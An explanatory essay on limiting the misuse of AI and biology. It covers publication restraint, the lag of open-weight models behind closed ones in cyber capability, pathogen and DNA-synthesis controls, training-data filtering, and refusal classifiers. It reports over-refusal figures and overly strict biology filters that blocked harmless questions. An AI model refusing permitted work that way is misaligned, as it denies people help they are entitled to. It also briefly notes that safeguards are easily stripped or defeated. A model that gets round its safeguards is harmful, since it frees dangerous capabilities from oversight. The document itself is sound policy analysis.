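But the alarm turned out to be largely mistaken. Food and Drug Administration scientists published the strain's genome in December 2014, and the following year scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that an antitoxin available from the start neutralized the toxin. Withholding may still have been a reasonable precaution in 2013, given what the researchers believed, but it kept outside scientists from using the paper to check the claim that had justified the secrecy. A rule for withholding should therefore require that some independent laboratories receive the full data immediately and be asked to test whether the danger is real.

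### Openness and restraint

Supporters of full publication make several arguments besides error-checking. Health officials cannot look for a dangerous change in a wild virus unless they know what the change is. Finding it early can matter a great deal, since early action can stop an outbreak. GAO recounts that Hong Kong did this with H5N1 in 1997 by killing all the poultry in its markets and chicken farms. Publishing results is also fair to the countries that supply virus samples, and they may stop supplying them if the results are secret. Finally, if a competent laboratory could work out the missing details in a few months, redaction would only briefly slow the few dangerous readers, while inconveniencing thousands of others.

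The case for restraint is that a journal can publish withheld details later but cannot take back what it has already published. Most readers of a virology paper also want to know what the team found and how strong the evidence is, and have no need for the exact method. Officials who monitor outbreaks do need the details, which is why the lack of a channel for sharing them confidentially mattered so much in 2012.

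Which side of this argument is right varies from case to case, depending on who can make better use of the information. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020) examined when publishing research helps people misuse a technology more than it helps others protect against misuse. The table turns their main factors into questions and gives illustrative answers for two examples.

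| Question | A flaw in a popular program | A way to make a virus spread |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Often, because others search the same code | Perhaps, but it could take years |
| Can attackers use it? | Yes, sometimes within hours | Only with a laboratory and skill |
| Can defenders put people to work on a solution? | Yes, starting with the program's maker | Yes, but few have the expertise |
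| Is there an adequate solution? | Usually a patch | Perhaps a vaccine, which may work only in part |
| How hard is it to deliver? | Easy for most users | Very hard, with billions of people to reach |

Disclosure has a good record in computer security because the answers in the first column mostly favor defenders. By custom, someone who finds a flaw tells the program's maker privately and publishes later, often after 90 days. The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly, and publication prompts users to install the fix. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness from this field without checking whether the same conditions held. For instance, a program that writes convincing scam messages exploits people's trust, which a software update can't fix.

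In 2026 the most pressing worry about open-weight models is hacking, so the comparison with software flaws is closer than it was in 2020. But a published flaw affects one program, and its maker has had time to prepare. The weights of a model good at finding flaws can help attackers look for new ones in any program, even one nobody maintains anymore.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI tried a compromise in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few plausible paragraphs. In February the company announced the model but withheld the full version, saying people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It then released larger versions in steps, a practice called staged release:

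- February: 124 million parameters
- May: 355 million
- August: 774 million
- November: 1.5 billion, the full model

Between steps, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with outside researchers to study the risks. It also built a detector that recognized about 95 percent of the full model's text. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

By then, withholding the last version protected very little. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had released their own model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 in computing to reproduce. The public had therefore gone without a model of that size for about six months, rather than the nine OpenAI chose.

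We cannot tell from GPT-2 whether staged release prevents harm, because nobody knows how much harm an immediate release would have done. GPT-2 was a weak model that wrote far worse than today's free chatbots. Releasing it in stages did let OpenAI watch how people used a smaller version before deciding on the next one. That works if danger grows gradually with model size, but if a harmful ability appears only in the largest version, experience with the smaller ones would not reveal it. Releasing the largest version is then as irreversible as releasing everything on the first day.

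### Why weights are more than a paper

A paper explains how its authors got a result, but readers must still do the work to reproduce it. Repeating the H5N1 experiments would have required a high-containment laboratory, live virus, trained staff and months of work. Publishing a model's weights, by contrast, releases the result itself. The developer has already paid for the training, and anyone who downloads the weights needs only enough computing power to run them, which can be rented.

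That copy is cheap to use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a long attack on simulated computer networks without human help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long run cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, compared with about $85 for the closed models it roughly matched.

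A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up the control it would have if it hosted the model only on its own servers. Training to refuse harmful requests remains in the released weights, but AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than it appeared in testing, the developer can act the same day, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only warn people.

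Open weights also have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, researchers can study how the model works inside, and nobody else can change or discontinue a copy that a user already has. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal. These are narrow tools, so limits on only the most capable general models would not affect them, but researchers and companies that need a strong general model would lose more. *The State of Open Source AI* also reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

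### How long withholding lasts

Keeping a model's weights private limits access to a capability only until an open-weight model matches it. How long that takes depends on the capability and on how people measure it.

The best open-weight models are now about three months behind closed models in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,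 was 177 days behind.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. The research group Epoch AI combines several security tests into one index. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was at a level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. The best closed models scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

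Both headline figures count back from the day of measurement, so they grow daily until a better open-weight model comes out. They measure how far behind the frontier someone using the best open-weight model is today. Measuring how long an ability stayed out of public reach requires stopping the count on the day the weights came out. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, about four months after GPT-5.5, the first generally available closed model above it in Epoch's figures. Counted this way, the delay from withholding was about two months in general ability and four in cybersecurity.

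Other measurements fall in a similar range but disagree on the details:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability between January and May 2026.
- AISI put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure came from 70 short tasks and the higher one from the simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.
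- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar to a closed model from December in general ability and to one from February in cybersecurity. By its tests, open-weight models were further behind in general ability, the opposite of Epoch AI's finding.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 test sets and found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

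All these comparisons use closed models that companies had announced. Raschka points out that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If so, they have had longer to prepare than the figures indicate, though outside defenders benefit from the extra time only if the company warns them.

### What a three-month delay buys

Suppose defenders start work when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, and they need 12 months to build a defense and get it to the people who need it. If an open-weight model has the same ability three months later, withholding the closed model's weights covers a quarter of that time. For the other nine months, anyone can download a model with the ability, and the defense is not ready.

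If the lag is *L* months, the defense takes *D* months, and *L* is less than *D*, withholding covers *L*/*D* of that time and leaves *D* − *L* months uncovered.

| Time to build and deliver the defense | Covered by a 3-month lag | Months uncovered | Covered by a 6-month lag | Months uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | All | 0 | All | 0 |
| 12 months | 25% | 9 | 50% | 6 |
| 24 months | 12.5% | 21 | 25% | 18 |

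The calculation generously assumes that the closed model's safeguards stop all misuse during the lag. If the lag is the 64 days that Kimi K3.1 Pro took, the share for a 12-month defense falls from 25 to about 18 percent.

It also assumes that defenders work equally fast whether or not the weights are public. Z.ai disputes that. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported its argument that advanced cyber defense tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, instead of being controlled by a few closed-model companies. If restricted access adds *x* months to the defenders' work, the uncovered period is *D* + *x* − *L* months, compared with *D* months if the developer had released the weights immediately. Withholding then helps only if *x* is smaller than *L*. In the 12-month example, one extra month of work still shortens the uncovered period by two months, but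 four extra months would lengthen it from 12 months to 13.

A developer can reduce *x* by giving many defenders early access, as Anthropic did to some extent with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar one. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and the flaws still had to be fixed after they were found. Still, if even a few thousand were repaired by late August, the delay had a concrete benefit.

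Z.ai made a much smaller concession with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls and gave selected security partners access. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company then released the weights under a license that allows almost any use. Two weeks is enough to warn software makers and fix a few urgent flaws, but it is only about 4 percent of a 12-month defense. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards at least 64 percent of the time.

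### When the delay is worth having

Uren (2026), writing in a cybersecurity newsletter on Lawfare, argued in June that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That is true if the aim is to keep such abilities from attackers permanently, but a delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders can complete most of a specific job in that time. A typical 90-day disclosure period would fit almost exactly into the current three-month lag.

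A repair protects nobody until it reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that an open-weight model could exploit flaws in the period between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. Companies that want to make good use of a lag should therefore also get fixes to users faster. Old equipment that nobody updates will stay vulnerable however long the lag is, and its owners may have to disconnect or replace it.

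In October 2026, so many critical flaws came to light that people called the month "Black October." Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to become real, and expected the surge of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. The surge came about two months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing does not show that the release caused it. Defenders with closed models were also searching for flaws, and every flaw they disclose adds to the count. Emergency security teams were reportedly under strain, which suggests that people can now find flaws faster than they can repair them. In that case, a longer lag helps only if there are also more people or better tools to do the repairs.

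A three-month lag would help defenders less in biology. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorized about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and three months is only 27 percent of that time. Vaccine developers also knew which virus they were fighting. If a model could help people make many different pathogens, developers would have no single target and could not start on a specific vaccine during the lag. Governments could instead prepare measures that work against many threats, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and better monitoring for new outbreaks. Most of these take years, so governments would have to begin before a dangerous model exists and use the lag to finish.

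## Controlling pathogens, synthetic DNA and biological data

A person who has read a dangerous paper or downloaded a capable model does not yet have a pathogen. To keep dangerous material from people who might misuse it, governments regulate the laboratories that hold it and, more recently, have had suppliers check orders for synthetic DNA. Both kinds of control take researchers' time and money, and that burden has been easier to measure than the amount of misuse the controls prevent.

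### Who may hold a dangerous pathogen

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria from a culture collection. Police recovered the vials unopened. No law barred Harris from having the bacteria, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud instead.

*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) describes how Congress closed the gap in two stages. A 1996 law led to the select agent rules, which required laboratories to register before shipping or receiving a listed pathogen or toxin. Then, in 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of laboratories that had the bacterium, but the list was probably incomplete because a laboratory that held the bacterium without transferring it did not have to register. A 2002 law extended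 registration to everyone who possesses or uses a listed agent. These duties come from a statute rather than grant conditions, so they also apply to private laboratories.

After registration, the government must also approve each person who will have access. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes the process. An official at the institution submits the person's name, and the person sends fingerprints and a form to the FBI. The law disqualifies several groups, including fugitives and people convicted of serious crimes. Approval lasted three years at the time. Some institutions added medical and psychological screening, which took a month or two, and a fuller background investigation, which could take three months to two years.

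Laboratories must also keep an inventory of their listed agents. Inspectors visit every year, or as often as needed, and compare the records with what is in the freezers. Since a 2010 presidential order, the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse have had stricter rules, including three physical barriers, an alarm system and continuing assessment of staff. By the end of 2012, the program covered more than 400 facilities and 13,171 people.

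The stricter rules were partly a response to the anthrax letters. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's main biodefense laboratory for 30 years, had sent them. Keeping outsiders away from pathogens does not stop a trusted employee from misusing them, and a background check can find only problems already on record. The rules also have less effect on agents that occur in nature than on smallpox, which survives only in laboratories.

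### The cost of anthrax and Ebola research

Dias and colleagues (2010), a team led by Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to measure how the laws of 2001 and 2002 had affected research. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared the counts with US funding. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper rose to | Rise compared with the control |
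|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Accounts of the study disagree about the control. Discover's *Study*, citing Scientific American, reported that the control's figures had not changed. But Morse gives the fall from 26 to 17, as does CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010), which appeared the day after the study. The error matters because an unchanged control would suggest that something specific to select agents caused the whole increase in cost. Papers per dollar fell by about a third even where the rules did not apply. Scientific American's *Diminishing returns?* described a similar decline across US science as funding rose.

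Even after allowing for the control, anthrax papers became nearly four times as expensive, but several things besides the rules could have contributed to the increase. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal experiments in high containment. Universities were also making scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could match the funding to particular papers.

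The surge in funding is probably the most important complication. The number of papers rose after 2002, so if each million dollars bought only 3 anthrax papers instead of 17, funding must have grown roughly sixfold or more. A field that grows so fast has to train newcomers and equip laboratories before it gets results. Some of the money may also have gone to developing vaccines, which can be expensive and produce few papers. Although *Klebsiella* research is a good control for trends that affected all of microbiology, it does little to account for a sudden rush of biodefense money.

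Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which helps run the select agent program, and had co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules. That gives him a reason to defend them, but his objections are sound, and they show that the study cannot measure how much regulation burdened research. Scientists' own accounts still leave little doubt that it did. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman says that some researchers thought paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that they were spending research money on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, recalled getting clearance for the highest-containment laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training at the level below. The Army has its own extra rules, so not all of that delay came from the select agent laws.

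More researchers published on these pathogens after 2002, and the work spread to more institutions, so the laws did not drive scientists out of the field overall. But many of the new authors did not stay, and turnover rose, with no similar rise among *Klebsiella* researchers. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. That decline is hard to attribute to the rules, which mainly restrict live, virulent bacteria.

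Totals can hide losses at particular institutions. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed people who had to comply with the rules. Some institutions had given up select agent research because of the expense, and delays could lead scientists to switch to unregulated work. Interviewees also worried that trained staff would take their skills abroad, a form of displacement. The study included too few people to show how common any of this was.

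### Thefts and losses

A count of papers cannot show whether the rules prevented a theft or an attack. The closest we have to a security record is the incident reports that laboratories must file. Morse cites a review of 727 reports from 2004 to 2010. Of these, 639 concerned possible releases, 88 concerned possible losses, and none concerned a theft. Investigators confirmed only one loss among 3,412 transfers between laboratories, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed that package.

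Seven years without a reported theft is reassuring, but there is no comparable record from before the rules, when thefts may have been just as rare. Undetected thefts would also not appear in the reports. By the 3/*n* rule for events that have not happened, the seven-year record is compatible with a true rate as high as almost one theft every two years.

Scientists who work under the rules mostly support them. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4 percent of investigators said the government should regulate these agents, and they considered the personal security check the most effective part. Casman objected to the duty to record exact volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Microbes multiply, so a precise volume is a poor guide to how much of an agent a laboratory has. Dropping these records but keeping the security checks would save time every day and probably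 reduce security only slightly.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Controls on laboratory stocks assume that a pathogen has to come from an existing sample. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesized genetic material, showing that this was no longer always true. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private organizations took the first steps to prevent misuse and by the mid-2000s had developed screening software that companies could use voluntarily. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains that the select agent rules apply only partly to synthetic DNA.

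Most biologists who need a piece of DNA order it online. The supplier can compare the order with a list of sequences of concern, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. A 2024 federal framework made screening a condition of life-science funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but it relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research told agencies to revise or replace the framework.

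The replacement, known as NSTM-6, came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out its main terms:

- **Buyers.** Anyone who receives federal life-science money, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers."
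- **Orders.** These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA.
- **Customers.** Suppliers must verify who is buying, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- **Testing.** The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test both the screening software and the suppliers.
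- **Penalties.** As under the July 2026 research policy, violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

Benchtop synthesizers need separate treatment because they make DNA in the user's laboratory, where no supplier sees the order. Under the new policy, the machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized. It may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has checked. The policy applies to new machines and encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to buy back or exchange those already in laboratories.

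The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and reach full force in October 2027, so there are no results to judge yet. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, gives the views of three American experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder and to give biosafety officers much more work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening necessary but warned that it does not cover every way of making a dangerous pathogen. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

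NIST's testing is the biggest improvement on the old framework. Biology's other review systems mostly depend on people describing their own work honestly, whereas NIST can send a supplier a test order to check its screening. But the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding," so a tight budget could end the testing that would show whether screening works.

### Buyers without federal money

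The policy's main gap is that it does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Agencies are supposed to encourage screening of all orders, but the policy includes no way to enforce this. This is a serious weakness because someone planning an attack is unlikely to have federal research funding. Most of the policy's protection against deliberate misuse therefore depends on whether suppliers extend the same checks to customers without federal funding.

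Many suppliers will probably screen their other orders too, because a company that has already paid for verified software to serve university customers can use it on every order at little extra cost. But customer checks take staff time for each new buyer, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start. NTI notes that the policy's own preamble describes this problem, in which responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip the safeguards.

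Screening coverage is still incomplete, and public figures on it need care because some are targets rather than measurements of current practice. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goal for 2030 that more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines screen both orders and customers. Sentinel Bio also wants 90 percent of suppliers to recognize sequences of concern in realistic tests.

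The same strategy calls for enough public uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. Openness usually improves oversight, and secrecy made the P3CO review hard to evaluate. For screening, NIST could reach a sensible compromise by publishing overall pass rates and how they change, and giving each supplier its own results privately.

Only Congress can require screening for every buyer. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial bill tracker, the Senate bill, S. 3741, would require binding rules within a year of enactment that make suppliers screen all orders for sequences of concern. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI sees strengths in both and wants their sponsors to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the customer is. As of mid-November neither bill had become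 law, and NTI was aiming for passage early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders has unusually broad support. Franz (2026), in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, argues that screening serves both security and commercial interests. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. FAI, which helped organize the letter, reports in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers.

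Both industries stand to gain from a universal rule. It would impose the same costs on the manufacturers' less careful competitors, and AI companies would face less pressure over what their models output if someone else controlled the materials. These interests are a reason for someone independent to write the technical standards, though they don't make the proposal wrong. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists the risk of industry capturing its regulator among the main challenges.

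A US law would not bind a foreign supplier that sells only to foreign customers. Hopkins expects the law to spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign companies that want American customers will have to meet American standards. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on screening. If their standards match, a supplier can build one system for all of them, and anyone trying to buy dangerous DNA has fewer places to order it without being screened.

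### Restricting new pathogen data

Another proposal would act earlier, by controlling the data used to train biological AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tests involving certain viruses when developers left data on those viruses out of their training. But filtering achieves less if anyone can download the same data and train another model on them. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the most worrying data before they become generally available, and their plan for reviewing such data includes an independent national board. More than 100 researchers at a meeting for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar endorsed data controls of some kind.

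The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data, with no restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive or escape detection |
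| 3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment |
| 4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms |

Access would become harder at each level. For less sensitive data, a provider might require a hardware security key, limit how much each user can download and log who downloaded what. The most sensitive data could stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved scientists run their programs on the data and take away only results that someone has checked. A model trained there on the most hazardous data would also have to stay there. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England, but nobody has shown that it works for training large AI models.

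The design addresses four problems from the history of biological oversight. Broad rules swept in harmless work, so the design leaves most data unrestricted and covers only new data. Terms such as "reasonably anticipated" left scientists unsure what was covered, so technical documents would define the levels as objective categories. The national board is meant to keep institutions from judging their own projects, and deadlines are meant to keep reviews from taking years. Officials would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

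Bloomfield and colleagues' levels assume that the most dangerous abilities will require measurements of what a virus does, not just its genetic sequence. This assumption may fail, and they acknowledge that some existing models predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone. If future models can work out the rest from public data, restricting new measurements would do little good. Testers could check this by training otherwise identical models with and without each type of data and comparing their abilities. Several of the proposed tools also need work. For example, hidden marks that would trace a leaked dataset to its source are hard to preserve when someone edits the data.

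Restricting data has the same weakness as restricting papers, since a foreign laboratory could publish an equivalent dataset. Its advantage over withholding a finished paper is that the rules would apply before the data exist and before thousands of people have a copy.

### A checkpoint that works with any model

DNA screening is different because it controls a material. A supplier checks what a customer has ordered, whether the idea came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so the check stays in place even if a developer releases its model's weights. NIST can also update its list of sequences as scientists learn more.

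A simple product shows why this matters. Suppose that *N* people attempt an attack, each with a chance *m* of getting a workable plan, a chance *g* of getting the materials and a chance *r* of managing everything else. The expected number of successes is

*N* × *m* × *g* × *r*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a new model doubles *m*, which doubles the expected number of successes. If screening then cuts *g* by three-quarters, the expected number falls to half the original (2 × 0.25 = 0.5). Screening removes the same share of the danger however good the model is, provided that the people it stops do not find the materials elsewhere and the model does not help people pass the check. NTI wants NIST to test screening software on AI-designed sequences because the second condition might not hold.

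Computer attacks have no close equivalent to this checkpoint. The attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a program, and the model can write the program. In the formula, *g* is close to 1 for almost everyone, so a supplier has little to withhold. The closest equivalent to a DNA company is a business that rents out computing power. It can check who its customers are, but it mostly sees how many processors they use and for how long, and a security team testing its own network may use them the same way. A small open-weight model can also run on hardware the attacker already owns.

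A fairly small number of DNA suppliers can protect everyone at once. The only comparable bottleneck for computer attacks is the hosted AI model, and it lasts only until an equally capable model is available to download. The other barriers in cybersecurity depend on each hospital, bank and water company installing its own updates and watching its own network, and one careless organization can be enough for an attacker.

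## Removing capabilities from a model, or limiting who may use them

When there is no DNA supplier to check an order, protection has to come from the model itself or from the company that runs it. Skeptics doubt this can work because they think nobody can separate misuse from benefit. Many examples from biology support that view. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, points out that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

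These examples show that some knowledge serves both beneficial and harmful purposes, but not how much knowledge does. Developers have tried to separate the two by filtering the training data, restricting which requests a model will answer, and limiting who may use it. Each approach has worked to some extent.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A language model learns about pathogens from the text its developer trains it on, so the developer can try leaving that text out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first posted in August 2025) by training several versions of one model from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The researchers left the text unfiltered for one version and, for the others, first removed documents that seemed related to biological threats.

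The filter had two stages. A keyword search first cleared about 92 percent of the main collection. A classifier, a small AI system trained to sort text, could then judge whether a flagged document was about dangerous biology or only mentioned a pathogen. The strict version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the search had flagged, more than 8 percent of the documents. A milder version used the classifier in the last part of training, where it removed about 5 percent of documents instead of 9. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model.

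To measure dangerous knowledge safely, the researchers used a public test whose harmless questions stand in for hazardous ones. Without a list of possible answers to choose from, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering had minor effects on general tests, which included ordinary biology questions, and caused no net loss outside biology. The filtered models also remained without the dangerous knowledge longer than models whose developers suppressed it after training. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models scored well below the unfiltered model.

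This is good evidence that a developer can remove much of a model's dangerous knowledge and keep nearly everything else. But vaccine developers and researchers who study dangerous pathogens are the most likely to need the information in the deleted documents, and general biology questions do not measure what they would lose.

O'Brien and colleagues list several limits. They tested models of only one size, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and relied on multiple-choice questions. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. Filtering also seems to work poorly against bad behavior such as toxic language. They suspect that it suits precise facts, which come from a small share of documents. If so, it will help less with hacking, because Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software came from general gains in coding and reasoning, which no developer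 wants to remove.

### Second thoughts about filtering

Further training restored some of the knowledge the filtered model lacked. Casper's claim, in a University of Oxford statement when the study came out, that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" even after further training was therefore too strong. By autumn 2026, O'Brien was somewhat worried that the paper had been too optimistic and that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, 2026).

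O'Brien's reason was that models can now do much of the work themselves. In 2025, a model that needed someone to supply the dangerous information seemed likely to add little, since that person could simply read it. O'Brien already knows how to code and still gets "tremendous uplift" from Claude agents that automate experiments. Similarly, a capable model that starts out without knowledge of a field could help someone who gives it the right papers.

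Readers of O'Brien's original announcement raised the concern that a model good enough at chemistry and biology might work out the missing knowledge, using the same reasoning that makes it valuable to legitimate users. If so, removing the danger would mean making the model worse at science. Experiments on a small model cannot show whether this would happen. According to the same discussion, Anthropic got similar results from filtering and OpenAI got negative ones, so it is uncertain how well filtering would work on other models.

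Many uses do not need a model that knows everything. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why models for specific public-sector tasks had to be trained on "everything in the world." A model that sorts tax forms could do without virology, with no noticeable effect on its work. Narrower training does not help with the general models that most people use.

Specialized biological models are narrower, and their developers can filter training data by organism. According to Chan and colleagues, the developers of the DNA model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Evo 2 and its predecessor could still help design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory.

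A later study partly reversed the exclusion, giving Evo 2 a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering data is not enough on its own. Filtering can also hinder vaccine makers, who need to recognize those variants.

### Blocking requests

Most safeguards on today's leading models leave the knowledge in the model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers to detect dangerous ones.

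Companies have set very different limits on what their models will answer. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Forbidden Science*, put 512 scientific questions to four models that are now obsolete. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 percent of them, Grok-2 refused 20 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 10 percent, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all. A model should refuse some of the questions, so these are not error rates. They are also weak evidence about biology, since 86 percent of the questions concerned controlled substances.

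Claude Fable 5 is a more recent example. Constantin reports that Anthropic's tests found the model could give someone trying to make a biological weapon significant help that was not available elsewhere. For that reason, the company sent almost all biology questions to an older model at launch, while acknowledging that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal."

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks, in which the older model answers, by about 85 percent in testing. If the test questions resembled users' actual requests, Anthropic had decided that Fable 5 could answer about 85 percent of the biology requests previously sent to the older model. Most of the improvement was in everyday questions about health and education, such as how to interpret a lab result.

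Biologists gained much less. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, describes the 85 percent as a fall in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Requests related to life-science research and development still go to the company's Opus models. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists, but these do not lift the biology filter.

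There are no public figures on how much research the filters have delayed, but benchmark scores in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* give a rough idea of what a researcher might lose.

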